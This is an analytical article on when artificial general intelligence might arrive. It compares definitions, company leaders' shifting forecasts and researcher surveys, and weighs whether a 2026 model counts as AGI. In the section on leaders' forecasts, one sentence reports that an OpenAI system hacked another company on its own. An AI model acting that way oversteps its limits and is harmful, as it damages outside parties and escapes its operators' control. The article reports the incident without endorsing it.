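# When artificial general intelligence might arrive, and what the uneven abilities of current AI systems say about it

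## What does a forecast of AGI claim?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Several companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, say they aim to build one. Executives at these companies, academic researchers and panels of forecasters give arrival dates ranging from 2027 to the second half of the century. Many of these people also say that current systems plan poorly over long periods and are uneven, strong at some hard tasks but weak at others that look easier.

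Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and ran it until August 2026, gave a forecast in a talk in New Delhi on 18 February 2026. Business Standard reported him as saying that AGI could be on the horizon in five to eight years, or roughly between 2031 and 2034. He called current systems "jagged intelligences" because they win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still make mistakes in elementary maths when a question is worded a certain way. He said they lack consistency, long-term planning and continual learning (lasting improvement from experience after release). Observer (2026) also carried his remark that today's models are "kind of frozen" when they are released.

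That is a definition, a date and a diagnosis, and they need different kinds of evidence.

Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, including creativity. He sets a high bar for creativity, which he takes to mean finding the right question or hypothesis. He thinks this is much harder than solving a conjecture someone else has posed. A definition is usable if two people looking at the same system would agree on whether it qualifies, though no experiment can show the definition to be false. Two people might well disagree about whether a system has "true creativity". Hassabis has since proposed a more concrete "Einstein Test", which a system would pass, essentially, if it could arrive at relativity knowing only the physics Einstein started from.

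The date is harder to check early. Before it arrives, a reader can only estimate whether it is right, by looking at how well the forecaster's earlier dates have held up and whether measured progress is fast enough to meet the new one. Hassabis has already changed his date. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that he now says AGI is two to three years away.

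Anyone with access to a model can test it today for the weaknesses Hassabis lists. They can pose the same problem in ten wordings and count the right answers, teach the model something on Monday and check on Friday whether it has retained it, or give it a job that takes a skilled person a month. But confirming every weakness would tell a researcher rather little about when AGI might arrive, because that also depends on how long the weaknesses will take to fix. One good idea might fix some of them, while others might remain for decades.

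### Medians, conditions and resolution criteria

Hassabis gave no probability for "five to eight years". He may have been nearly certain of that window, or it may have been his best guess, with much earlier or later dates still possible. Careful forecasters avoid this ambiguity by giving a probability distribution, which spreads 100% of their belief over the possible years, with some left for "never". The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Someone with a median of 2045 may still see a one in five chance that AGI arrives by 2032, and need not think 2045 itself is an especially likely year.

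*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median year for AGI that assumes AGI arrives this century. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records on short-range questions). The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100. If it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these conditional chances by 80% gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The year of even odds is then around 2057, so summarizing the survey as "experts expect AGI by 2050" gives a date about seven years too early. These figures are rough because they combine the medians of separate answers.

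Other conditions concern what people do. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecast in November 2026 that an AI able to take over AI research would probably arrive in 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the forecast in his newsletter thezvi, includes its proviso, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", without which the forecast would be a bolder claim. If governments or companies cause such a slowdown and 2027 passes without this kind of AI, that won't show that the forecast was wrong.

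A forecast also needs resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether the event has happened. Claims by Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, show what goes wrong without them. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman offered him what Fortune (2026) called a very unusual metric for AGI, an AI that could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang answered that AGI had been achieved. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026), he was thinking of a briefly viral app, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. In September he announced AGI again, this time because of a new OpenAI model. Roytburg (2026) observed in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that he did not mention the billion-dollar company.

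The forecasting site Metaculus instead uses a list of specific tests. Its question on "weakly general" AI resolves when a single system passes a Turing-style conversation test, scores 90% on a set of pronoun puzzles that require common sense, matches the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. These tests don't define general intelligence, but two people could apply them independently and reach the same answer. The Forecasting Research Institute will settle its question by vote, counting AGI as having arrived once more than half of its panel agrees that it exists. A vote handles unexpected developments better than a list of tests written years earlier, but it also makes the forecast partly a prediction about the panellists.

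### The definitions side by side

The table lists the milestones behind most published dates, along with two other definitions that matter to the argument over whether AGI is already here. One comes from OpenAI's Charter, the company's founding statement of purpose. The other, from *A Definition of AGI* by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, draws on a standard theory of human cognition and scores AI systems in ten equally weighted domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception.

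| Milestone | What has to be true | Human yardstick | Physical work counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's AGI | One system has every human cognitive ability, up to scientific creativity, without jaggedness | The full human range, including the best | No |
| "Minimal AGI" (Shane Legg, DeepMind co-founder) | An artificial agent can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do | A typical person | No |
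| OpenAI's Charter | Highly autonomous systems outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Human workers | Not excluded |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | An AI matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | A well-educated adult | No |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Human workers | Yes |
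| Full automation of labour (FAOL) | Machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Human workers | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute | A commercial system outperforms professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than 5 times the cost of human labour | The 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 performance | No |
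| Metaculus, "weakly general" | One system passes the four tests described above | Fixed scores | No |
| Metaculus, "general" | One system passes a long adversarial Turing test, assembles a model car, and scores highly on broad exam questions and programming problems | Fixed scores | Yes, the model car |
| Automated Coder (AI Futures Project) | A leading lab would sooner lose its human software engineers than its coding AI | The lab's own engineers | No |
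| Superhuman AI Researcher (same) | AI can take over AI research | AI researchers | No |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (same) | AI can automate all white-collar work | Top experts | No |

Legg and Hassabis founded the same company but set very different bars for AGI, Legg at the typical person and Hassabis at the whole range of human ability. The bar can also vary within a single source. The Forecasting Research Institute's post gives respondents' criterion as beating "the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", but a footnote refers to beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote requires a higher level of performance, but not across all the work. Secondhand summaries will differ depending on which version the writer copied.

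Some forecasts give a date for a consequence of AI rather than a capability. Mowshowitz lists several that people have in mind when they talk about timelines, including the first large effect on the physical world and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

The 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts offers the best evidence of how much wording alone can move a forecast date. Its aggregate forecast gave a median date of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. That 69-year gap is three times the gap between the AI Futures Project's 2027 and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050. Yet the two milestones are nearly the same event. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should also be able to do every occupation, and FAOL should, if anything, come first.

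The questions also differed in other ways. The HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the FAOL question followed a series of questions about particular jobs. "Every occupation" may also make people think of judges and nurses, and "every task" of something more like a benchmark. None of these differences seems big enough to justify a 69-year gap. More likely, many respondents had no settled view of the date and the phrasing partly determined their answers, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any single survey median.

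### One system against the definitions

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its competitors have since released newer models, but Astra is the useful test case because OpenAI's president has claimed that it is AGI and outsiders have measured its abilities in some detail.

Astra clearly doesn't meet the definitions of HLMI and FAOL, because both cover physical jobs such as plumbing and nursing, and Astra is software that works on a computer. For the same reason, it doesn't meet the criteria of Metaculus's "general" question, which include assembling a model car.

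GPT-6 Astra almost certainly fails the Forecasting Research Institute's definition too, because it falls short in office work. The definition covers every office occupation and nine tasks in ten within each. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* gives the company's figures: 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer; 59.3% on the realistic office tasks of Agents' Last Exam; and 41.4% on AutomationBench, where a model has to automate a workflow of several steps. These figures come without human scores for comparison, so they do not measure how far Astra is from a professional in the top tenth. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found Astra did worse than its predecessor in customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

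Astra falls short of Hassabis's standard on at least one of the abilities he named. The consultancy Forrester, though sympathetic to the claim that AGI has arrived, concedes in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that what Astra learns during a session "dies with the run". Astra's abilities also look uneven. OpenAI reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, compared with that 41.4% on business workflows, though scores from different tests are not directly comparable.

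Several definitions leave open whether Astra counts as AGI. OpenAI's Charter requires a system to beat people at only "most" economically valuable work, and nobody has measured the share at which Astra does. Much of that work is physical, which counts against it. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% but have published no figure for Astra. Under their weighting, a system that stores no long-term memories cannot pass 90%, because it loses the whole of one domain. Whether Astra meets Legg's definition of minimal AGI depends on whether learning a job over several weeks is something people typically do, and it surely is. Astra looks able to pass Metaculus's four "weakly general" tests, but someone has to run all four on one system. One AI Futures Project milestone depends on whether OpenAI would rather lose its engineers than its coding AI, which only OpenAI knows. Two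 months after Astra came out, the project still placed its two later milestones in the future.

Astra does meet some definitions of AGI. Forrester wrote in August 2025 that a first stage, "competent" AGI, would act effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, and it now judges that Astra qualifies. Forrester deserves credit for writing its criteria down beforehand, but it is odd to call a system "general" when it needs a specific domain and a supervisor. An older and more interesting claim comes from Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford, who argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas tells Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while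 the first large language models were general but barely articulate. On that view, AGI arrived years ago, and the only thing left to forecast is how much it will improve.

### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

OpenAI's claim was weaker than the headlines about it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters at the launch that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Business Standard pointed out that the launch materials contain no formal claim. A few days later Brockman wrote that the era had begun "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", as quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). It is hard to see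 what observation would count against a claim this vague.

His chief executive, Sam Altman, has been no more consistent. Altman said in late 2025 that AGI "kinda went whooshing by", according to NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost*. 吴 (2026) reports in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* that shortly before Astra's release, Altman was calling AGI an extremely vague term and came close to dismissing it as marketing.

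The best evidence for OpenAI's position is Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on one that preserves its reasoning between requests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, called this meaningful progress towards generalisation but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, because closed puzzles with fixed rules leave out most of what makes the real world difficult.

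Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, objected that Huang's announcement came with "no evidence and no definitions", and asked whether Huang, who sells the chips, had a financial incentive to make it. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had drawn up a list of ten things an AGI should be able to do, and Marcus reckons that Astra can do one or two of them. One item is writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which very few well-educated adults could do, although Roytburg presents the list as a way of making the "well-educated adult" tangible. Forrester complains that critics are raising the bar for AGI towards superintelligence, and it is right about that item at least.

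Each camp, then, accuses the other of changing the definition. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026) respond to an early 2026 essay in *Nature* that claimed AGI was already here. They argue that the term originally meant flexible competence that carries over to new situations, and that later writers weakened it, first to broad benchmark performance and then to a share of economically useful work. That is a fair account of OpenAI's Charter. They also argue that high scores on familiar tests are weak evidence that a system can handle new situations. This point was stronger in February than it is now, since ARC-AGI-3 tests systems in environments they have not seen. Their objection about reliability in open-ended work remains, and the AutomationBench score supports it.

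Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, also says that AGI has not been achieved. He told Roytburg about asking GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, to move his old playlists from one music service to another. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. He proposes looking for signs of AGI in real interest rates, which should rise by about a percentage point for each point of extra economic growth that investors expect. If investors believed the talk of 10% growth, real rates would be near 10%, but they are far lower. This is decent evidence of what investors expect, but weaker evidence of what Astra can do, because a very capable system could still take many years to change the economy.

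Much of the disagreement between developers is about whether a system with uneven, or "jagged", abilities can count as AGI. Hassabis says that a truly general system shouldn't be jagged. Brockman, speaking some months before the Astra launch, expected AGI within a couple of years. He said it was "still going to be jagged", but that its minimum level of ability would be high enough for almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer. Because they set different requirements for AGI, the two could give different dates even if they agreed on every test result.

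## What do the leaders of AI companies predict?

The people who run or founded the main AI companies give dates for AGI ranging from late 2025, when Sam Altman thought it had already passed, to 2036, the end of a range Hassabis gave in January 2026. The table lists their statements up to early December 2026, with phrases like "two to three years" converted to calendar years. It also includes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models; Elon Musk, who runs xAI; and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. It omits Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, for lack of a dated AGI forecast.

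| Who | When | Milestone | What he said | Years implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | January 2025 | AGI (every human cognitive ability) | Three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| Hassabis | December 2025 | AGI | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | AGI, with physical intelligence added | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
| Hassabis | February 2026 | AGI | Five to eight years | 2031–2034 |
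| Hassabis | April 2026 | AGI | "Very good chance" within five years | By 2031 |
| Hassabis | About June 2026 | AGI | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |
| Legg | Late 2011 | Human-level AI | 50% | By 2028 |
| Legg | December 2025 | Minimal AGI | 50% | By 2028 |
| Legg | December 2025 | Full AGI | Three to six years after minimal AGI | About 2031–2034 |
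| Legg | September 2026 | Minimal AGI | 50% | By 2028 |
| Legg | Late November 2026 | AGI | 65% | By 2028 |
| Altman | Late 2025 | AGI | Already gone by | Past |
| Altman | July 2026 | The singularity | Already here | Past |
| Brockman | Some months before September 2026 | AGI, still jagged | A couple of years | About 2028 |
| Brockman | September 2026 | AGI | Personally believes OpenAI has reached it | Past |
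| Amodei | January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | Two to three years | 2027 to early 2028 |
| Amodei | Reported October 2026 | A turning point for AGI | 2026 to 2027 | 2026–2027 |
| Musk | Reported October 2026 | AI smarter than the smartest human | This year or next | 2026–2027 |
| LeCun | Reported October 2026 | Proof of being on the right path | Five years, at best | No AGI date |

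Legg is the only one who puts a number on his confidence, and several of the other entries are barely forecasts.

Altman's claims are about the past. He made the second, that the singularity has begun, days after OpenAI's technology had hacked another company on its own, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). The singularity is a hypothetical stage at which technology changes too fast for anyone to predict what comes next. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that on 30 November he was writing about how smart society should let superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) become, which suggests he doesn't think it is here yet. The next day he told an Amazon conference that AI progress would speed up again in 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new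 renaissance'* (2026). He also said that by the end of that year people's expectations of AI would have "totally changed", a prediction too vague to score.

In April, Brockman told the journalist Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate over how far text models can go was settled, saying "it is going to go to AGI". Within months, his predicted date for AGI then moved from a couple of years away to the present.

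Amodei's first predicted date comes from remarks at Davos, as reported by Kanchwala. His second date, Musk's and LeCun's are the weakest entries in the table. All three come from 程浅's *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (2026), which gives each man a single line and doesn't say when he made the remark.

### A check on repeated forecasts

Before AGI arrives, a reader can check a forecaster who has given several dates by plotting the predicted year against the date of each statement. The line is flat if the forecaster names the same year every time. It rises by a year each year if the forecaster always says AGI is ten years away, and it falls if the forecaster has come to expect AGI sooner.

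A forecaster acting in good faith can produce a gently rising line. Suppose that in January 2027 someone thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 20 years, so their median is January 2037. If four years pass without AGI, the remaining possibilities run from 2031 to 2047 and the median becomes 2039, although the forecaster hasn't changed their mind about anything. Even the fusion line can be coherent, because someone who sees the same 7% chance of AGI every year will always have a median about ten years off. But that view implies that the field is getting no closer to AGI, which no AI executive believes.

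Forecasts of AGI's arrival can also be suspect if they keep moving earlier. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," Hassabis said in October, in a Wall Street Journal Magazine profile that Mint published as *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. New evidence can justify repeated revisions, but a forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should make it now. Many revisions in the same direction mean either that developments kept exceeding expectations or that the forecaster was slow to account for them.

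### Hassabis's dates

Hassabis's prediction moved later, then earlier again. In January 2025 he told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, that AGI was probably three to five years away, which puts the middle of his range in early 2029. By that December he was saying five to ten years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), which moved the middle to 2033. The middle was still 2033 in January 2026, then moved to 2032 in February, 2030 in about June and spring 2029 in October.

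Taking the middle of any range he gave, Hassabis's predicted date moved more than four years later in eleven months, faster than the fusion line, and then more than four years earlier in the next ten. It is now within a few months of his January 2025 prediction. Tom's Guide describes his estimates as increasingly aggressive, which is true if the series starts in December 2025. The middle of a range is a crude summary, and Hassabis may not have meant it as his best guess, but the swing remains under any other reading of "three to five" and "five to ten" years.

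Kanchwala calls the exact trajectory of Hassabis's predictions disputed, because news outlets cite different earlier figures. Putting the figures in chronological order resolves most of the dispute. The October profile says he predicted three to five years "earlier this year", which matches what he said around June but not in January or February. For the June talk at Stanford, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) gives three to five years with an error of at most one year, and the transcript Gary Marcus quotes gives roughly the same window, "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year".

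Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, treats that Stanford remark and the one from Davos in January as the views of two different men. He sides with the one who expects AGI later, and adds that it won't arrive this decade. The charge of inconsistency is only partly fair, because the predicted windows meet at 2031 and Hassabis could have changed his mind in the more than four months between the two statements.

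In April, Hassabis said on a podcast that his view had not changed since 2010, when Legg predicted that AGI would take 20 years, which would mean 2030. "I think we're pretty much on track," he said, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. But three months earlier, he had given a range that began in 2031.

A change in his definition of AGI could explain the change in his predicted date. In January 2025 his definition already required every human cognitive ability, including the creativity to invent a game like Go. At Davos a year later he repeated this ("and I mean all") and added physical intelligence, pointing to elite athletes and saying that robotics was "still way off". In October he again described AGI as matching the full cognitive range of the human brain, and Mint's account doesn't mention physical intelligence.

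The physical part therefore appears only in January 2026. If robotics is the slow part, dropping it would bring the date closer, but it can't explain much. His February definition was also purely cognitive, and the middle of his range had come down by only about a year. The other three years or so of movement came afterwards, under the same definition. (The details of the Einstein Test do vary between reports. Kanchwala has an AI trained on knowledge up to 1911 deriving general relativity, and 程浅 has one trained on knowledge from before 1901 deriving Einstein's papers of 1905. That looks more like loose reporting than a moving target.)

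Marcus is right to want to know what changed, since at Davos Hassabis had called current systems "nowhere near" the creativity he requires of AGI. Hassabis also said there that AGI probably needs one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that scaling up existing ideas might be enough, but that if pushed he would bet against it. In April he still listed several missing advances and thought the returns from scaling were "a bit less" than at first. Tom's Guide attributes his growing confidence partly to autonomous agents, which carry out multistep tasks with tools. 澎湃新闻 points to progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs, which seems an odd basis for a forecast about general intelligence. Neither development amounts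 to the breakthroughs he had said were missing.

### Legg's date

Legg has given roughly the same forecast for 15 years: a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI* traces it to a late 2011 post on his blog and reports that he repeated it in October 2023, adding that he wouldn't be surprised if AGI failed to arrive by 2028. He stood by the forecast at a festival in March 2024, according to AI Business' *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024). CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that in a September 2026 interview he was still "comfortable" with it and called it premature to say that AGI had been achieved.

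Legg's forecast is a flat line on the graph, but keeping it at 50% by 2028 became a bolder position as the deadline approached, because the implied annual chance of AGI rose. In 2011, with some 17 years left, 50% worked out at about 4% a year. By September 2026, it required about 26% a year if "by 2028" means the end of that year, or 42% if it means the start. To keep saying 50%, Legg had to believe that progress was on schedule.

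Legg's definition of AGI needs the same check as Hassabis's. Legg now separates minimal AGI, which matches a typical person, from full AGI, which covers the whole range of human abilities, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. In 2024 he described a system able to do "the sorts of cognitive things people can do", and perhaps more. That is closer to minimal AGI, so he has probably been consistent since at least then. His 2011 forecast is harder to classify because "human-level" could mean either. If it meant full AGI, his date has slipped by several years, even though it appears unchanged.

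He proposes a demanding test for minimal AGI, which starts by checking whether a system can do everything people typically do. Teams of people then get full access to the system's workings and spend months looking for a weak point.

Then in late November Inc. Russia reported that Legg had raised his estimate to 65%. The article presents the rise alongside a run of scientific results produced with AI that month. The most prominent was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, by an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude. The proof has passed independent technical checks, though the institute that offers a prize for it has not yet recognised it. The article doesn't quote Legg connecting his estimate to these results, and it would be slightly strange for him to do so, because minimal AGI depends on whether a system can do all the ordinary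 things, and a spectacular proof is poor evidence of that.

The increase of 15 percentage points in Legg's estimate is also a smaller change than it sounds. If the monthly chance of AGI is constant, a 65% chance by the start of 2028 puts his median at about August 2027, and a 65% chance by the end of 2028 puts it at about April 2028. Either way, his median moved less than nine months earlier, while the middle of Hassabis's range moved more than four years earlier between January and October.

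In December 2025, Legg's forecast of full AGI between 2031 and 2034 fell within Hassabis's range of five to ten years. By October, Hassabis expected full AGI around the date by which Legg thought minimal AGI was as likely as not. Unless Legg also now expects full AGI several years earlier, two founders of the same laboratory disagree substantially about when it will arrive.

The rest of the table provides less data for this check. Amodei's two entries are consistent with a flat or slightly falling line, and the window he gave at Davos opens in January 2027, so we can judge it soon. Musk's "this year or next" would become the fusion line if he repeated it every year. 程浅 reports that he has made the prediction repeatedly but doesn't date the earlier occasions.

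### What leaders know that outsiders don't

Executives at AI companies can already try models due for release next year. When Brockman said in April that OpenAI had "line of sight to much better models coming this year", hardly anyone outside the company could examine the systems he meant. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters published by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, says company leaders have the best view of the next generation of AI and are among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic.

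They also have better measurements. OpenAI tracks its models' perplexity, which measures how well they predict text. A model with a perplexity of 20 is about as unsure of the next word as someone choosing among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better. NDTV Profit reports that the company calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and had treated it as commercially sensitive. Zvi notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has now published the figures for its base models over time. These should help outsiders see whether progress is speeding up, but they won't show when AGI will arrive, because nobody knows what perplexity an AGI would have.

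Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August, told the Financial Times that AI models increasingly help to build their successors and that this is behind the recent leap in Google's systems (Business Standard, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, 2026). If he is right, outsiders who extrapolate from released models will tend to expect AGI later than it arrives. But he is an executive describing his own company's products, and the evidence is inside the company.

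Seeing an unreleased model helps leaders forecast the next year and perhaps the year after, but hardly helps them forecast 2035. Their inside knowledge should therefore count for more now that they are giving dates two years away than when they were giving dates ten years away. Even so, Hassabis and Legg give different dates, though they presumably see many of the same results at DeepMind.

### Reasons to discount them

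Leaders of AI companies have an obvious financial incentive to predict that AGI will arrive soon. Early in 2026, Forbes India's *Sam Altman* described OpenAI as having $13 billion in annual revenue and reportedly seeking another $100 billion of investment at a valuation of $830 billion. That valuation is easier to defend if AGI is close. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November, according to Zvi's *AI #195*, and Isomorphic Labs raised $2.1 billion in May. Altman has no direct stake in OpenAI, so his personal incentive is weaker than the company's, though he still has to finance it.

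The table roughly fits this suspicion. The earliest dates come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which need outside investors, and until October the later ones came from DeepMind, which Google can fund without them. This is only suggestive, because the companies also define the milestone differently. Incentives also don't explain changes in the predictions well. Google had as much reason to excite people in December 2025 as in January, yet Hassabis's date moved back by four years in between. At Davos he complained that people had turned AGI into a marketing term.

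OpenAI has also done things that are hard to explain as salesmanship. It says that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September had a "real competitive cost", and Brockman said the company had halted a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. These actions suggest that the leaders believe much of what they say about powerful AI being near. The evidence is weaker because this claim of competitive harm comes from OpenAI itself, and because a warning about superintelligence also advertises a company that expects to build it.

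Some leaders adjust their language for public-spirited reasons. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis acknowledged he meant some of his urgent talk to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously. Even when the motive is sincere, a forecast worded to prompt action is not quite a report of what the forecaster believes. Recruitment could plausibly encourage urgent talk too, since ambitious researchers would rather work on something that will happen during their careers, but there is little direct evidence that it affects anyone's predicted date.

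Selection probably matters more than any of these, and it doesn't require dishonesty. People who thought AGI was a century away generally didn't found companies to build it. Legg recalled in 2024 that for a long time people wouldn't even work on AGI safety because they thought AGI was 100 years away. He came to believe in it in 2001, after reading a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. DeepMind wasn't founded until 2010, so its need for money can't have caused his belief, but that belief is a large part of why people now ask him when AGI will arrive.

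80,000 Hours concludes that progress will most likely be slower than the leaders expect, "but maybe only by a few years". That seems about right as a correction to the dates themselves. Selection and standing incentives affect a leader's forecasts both before and after a revision, so they distort the date more than the change in it. A change can therefore be informative even when the date is biased, but how informative depends on who makes it. Legg gave the same forecast for 15 years before changing it. Hassabis has moved his by four years in each direction since January 2025, so another move of a year or two from him would be fairly weak evidence that anything had happened.

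## What do researchers and forecasting panels predict?

Surveys reduce this selection problem because they ask hundreds or thousands of people who never founded a company to build AGI. Most of these people expect AGI later than the company leaders do. In December 2024, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, would arrive by 2042. The exception is Metaculus, where the forecast date for "general" AI was 2032 in July 2026.

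### Early polls

For more than fifty years, computer scientists have been asked when machines might match human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a poll from about 1972 in which only 1% of 67 British and American researchers expected a computer to have adult human intelligence within ten years. In 2006, organisers of a conference at Dartmouth College asked 123 participants when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. About 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never".

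Müller and Bostrom, both philosophers, ran a poll in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people in four groups: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI, people who had attended two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and 100 of the most cited authors in the field. Of these, 170 replied. They also used the term HLMI, but defined it as a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is a much lower bar than being able to do every task. The median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance of such a machine, 2040 for a 50% chance, and 2075 for a 90% chance.

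People who had chosen to attend conferences on AGI strongly influenced the 2040 figure. They supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and their median was 2040. The other three groups answered the same questions and had medians between 2048 and 2050, with the most cited authors at 2050.

Müller and Bostrom warned that predictions of when AGI will arrive tend to fall about 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made, and the median prediction in their own survey was about 27 years ahead.

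### The AI Impacts surveys

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, which has polled researchers published at leading AI venues four times. The table shows the year in which the combined forecast reaches 50% for HLMI and for full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could carry out every occupation.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Years ahead | FAOL | Years ahead |
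|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 | 122 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 | 142 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) presented the first survey's results, from authors at two machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts published the second survey's results in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), though the group's later paper gives 2060 as the HLMI date from that survey. For the third survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues invited authors from six venues. AI Impacts published the fourth in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates in the table's last row come from an account of it on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek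 lázadói félnek* (2026).

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) confirms that the questions hardly changed between rounds, so new wording can't explain the movement in the dates. The HLMI date moved by only two years between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 12 years earlier in little more than a year, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. The most obvious explanation for the 12-year jump is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released between the second and third surveys. The wider pool of authors surveyed in 2023 may also have contributed, although AI Impacts found that answers about extinction risk stayed similar after the change.

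The date in the FAOL column moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, while the HLMI date moved slightly earlier. The two milestones describe nearly the same event, so no single piece of news about AI should move their dates in opposite directions. Both dates have moved earlier since 2022, and that shared direction is better evidence than either date.

### How many answers become one date

AI Impacts randomly assigns each person one of two versions of its question. In the fixed-years version, respondents give the probability that HLMI will exist after three set numbers of years. In the fixed-probabilities version, they give the number of years until the probability reaches three set levels. Both versions produce three pairs of a year and a probability, rather than a single predicted year. *Forecasting AI Progress (2022)*, which covers a separate 2019 survey with the same two versions, quotes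 the first as "How likely is it that HLMI exists in 10 years?" and describes the second as asking for the number of years until a 10% or 50% probability.

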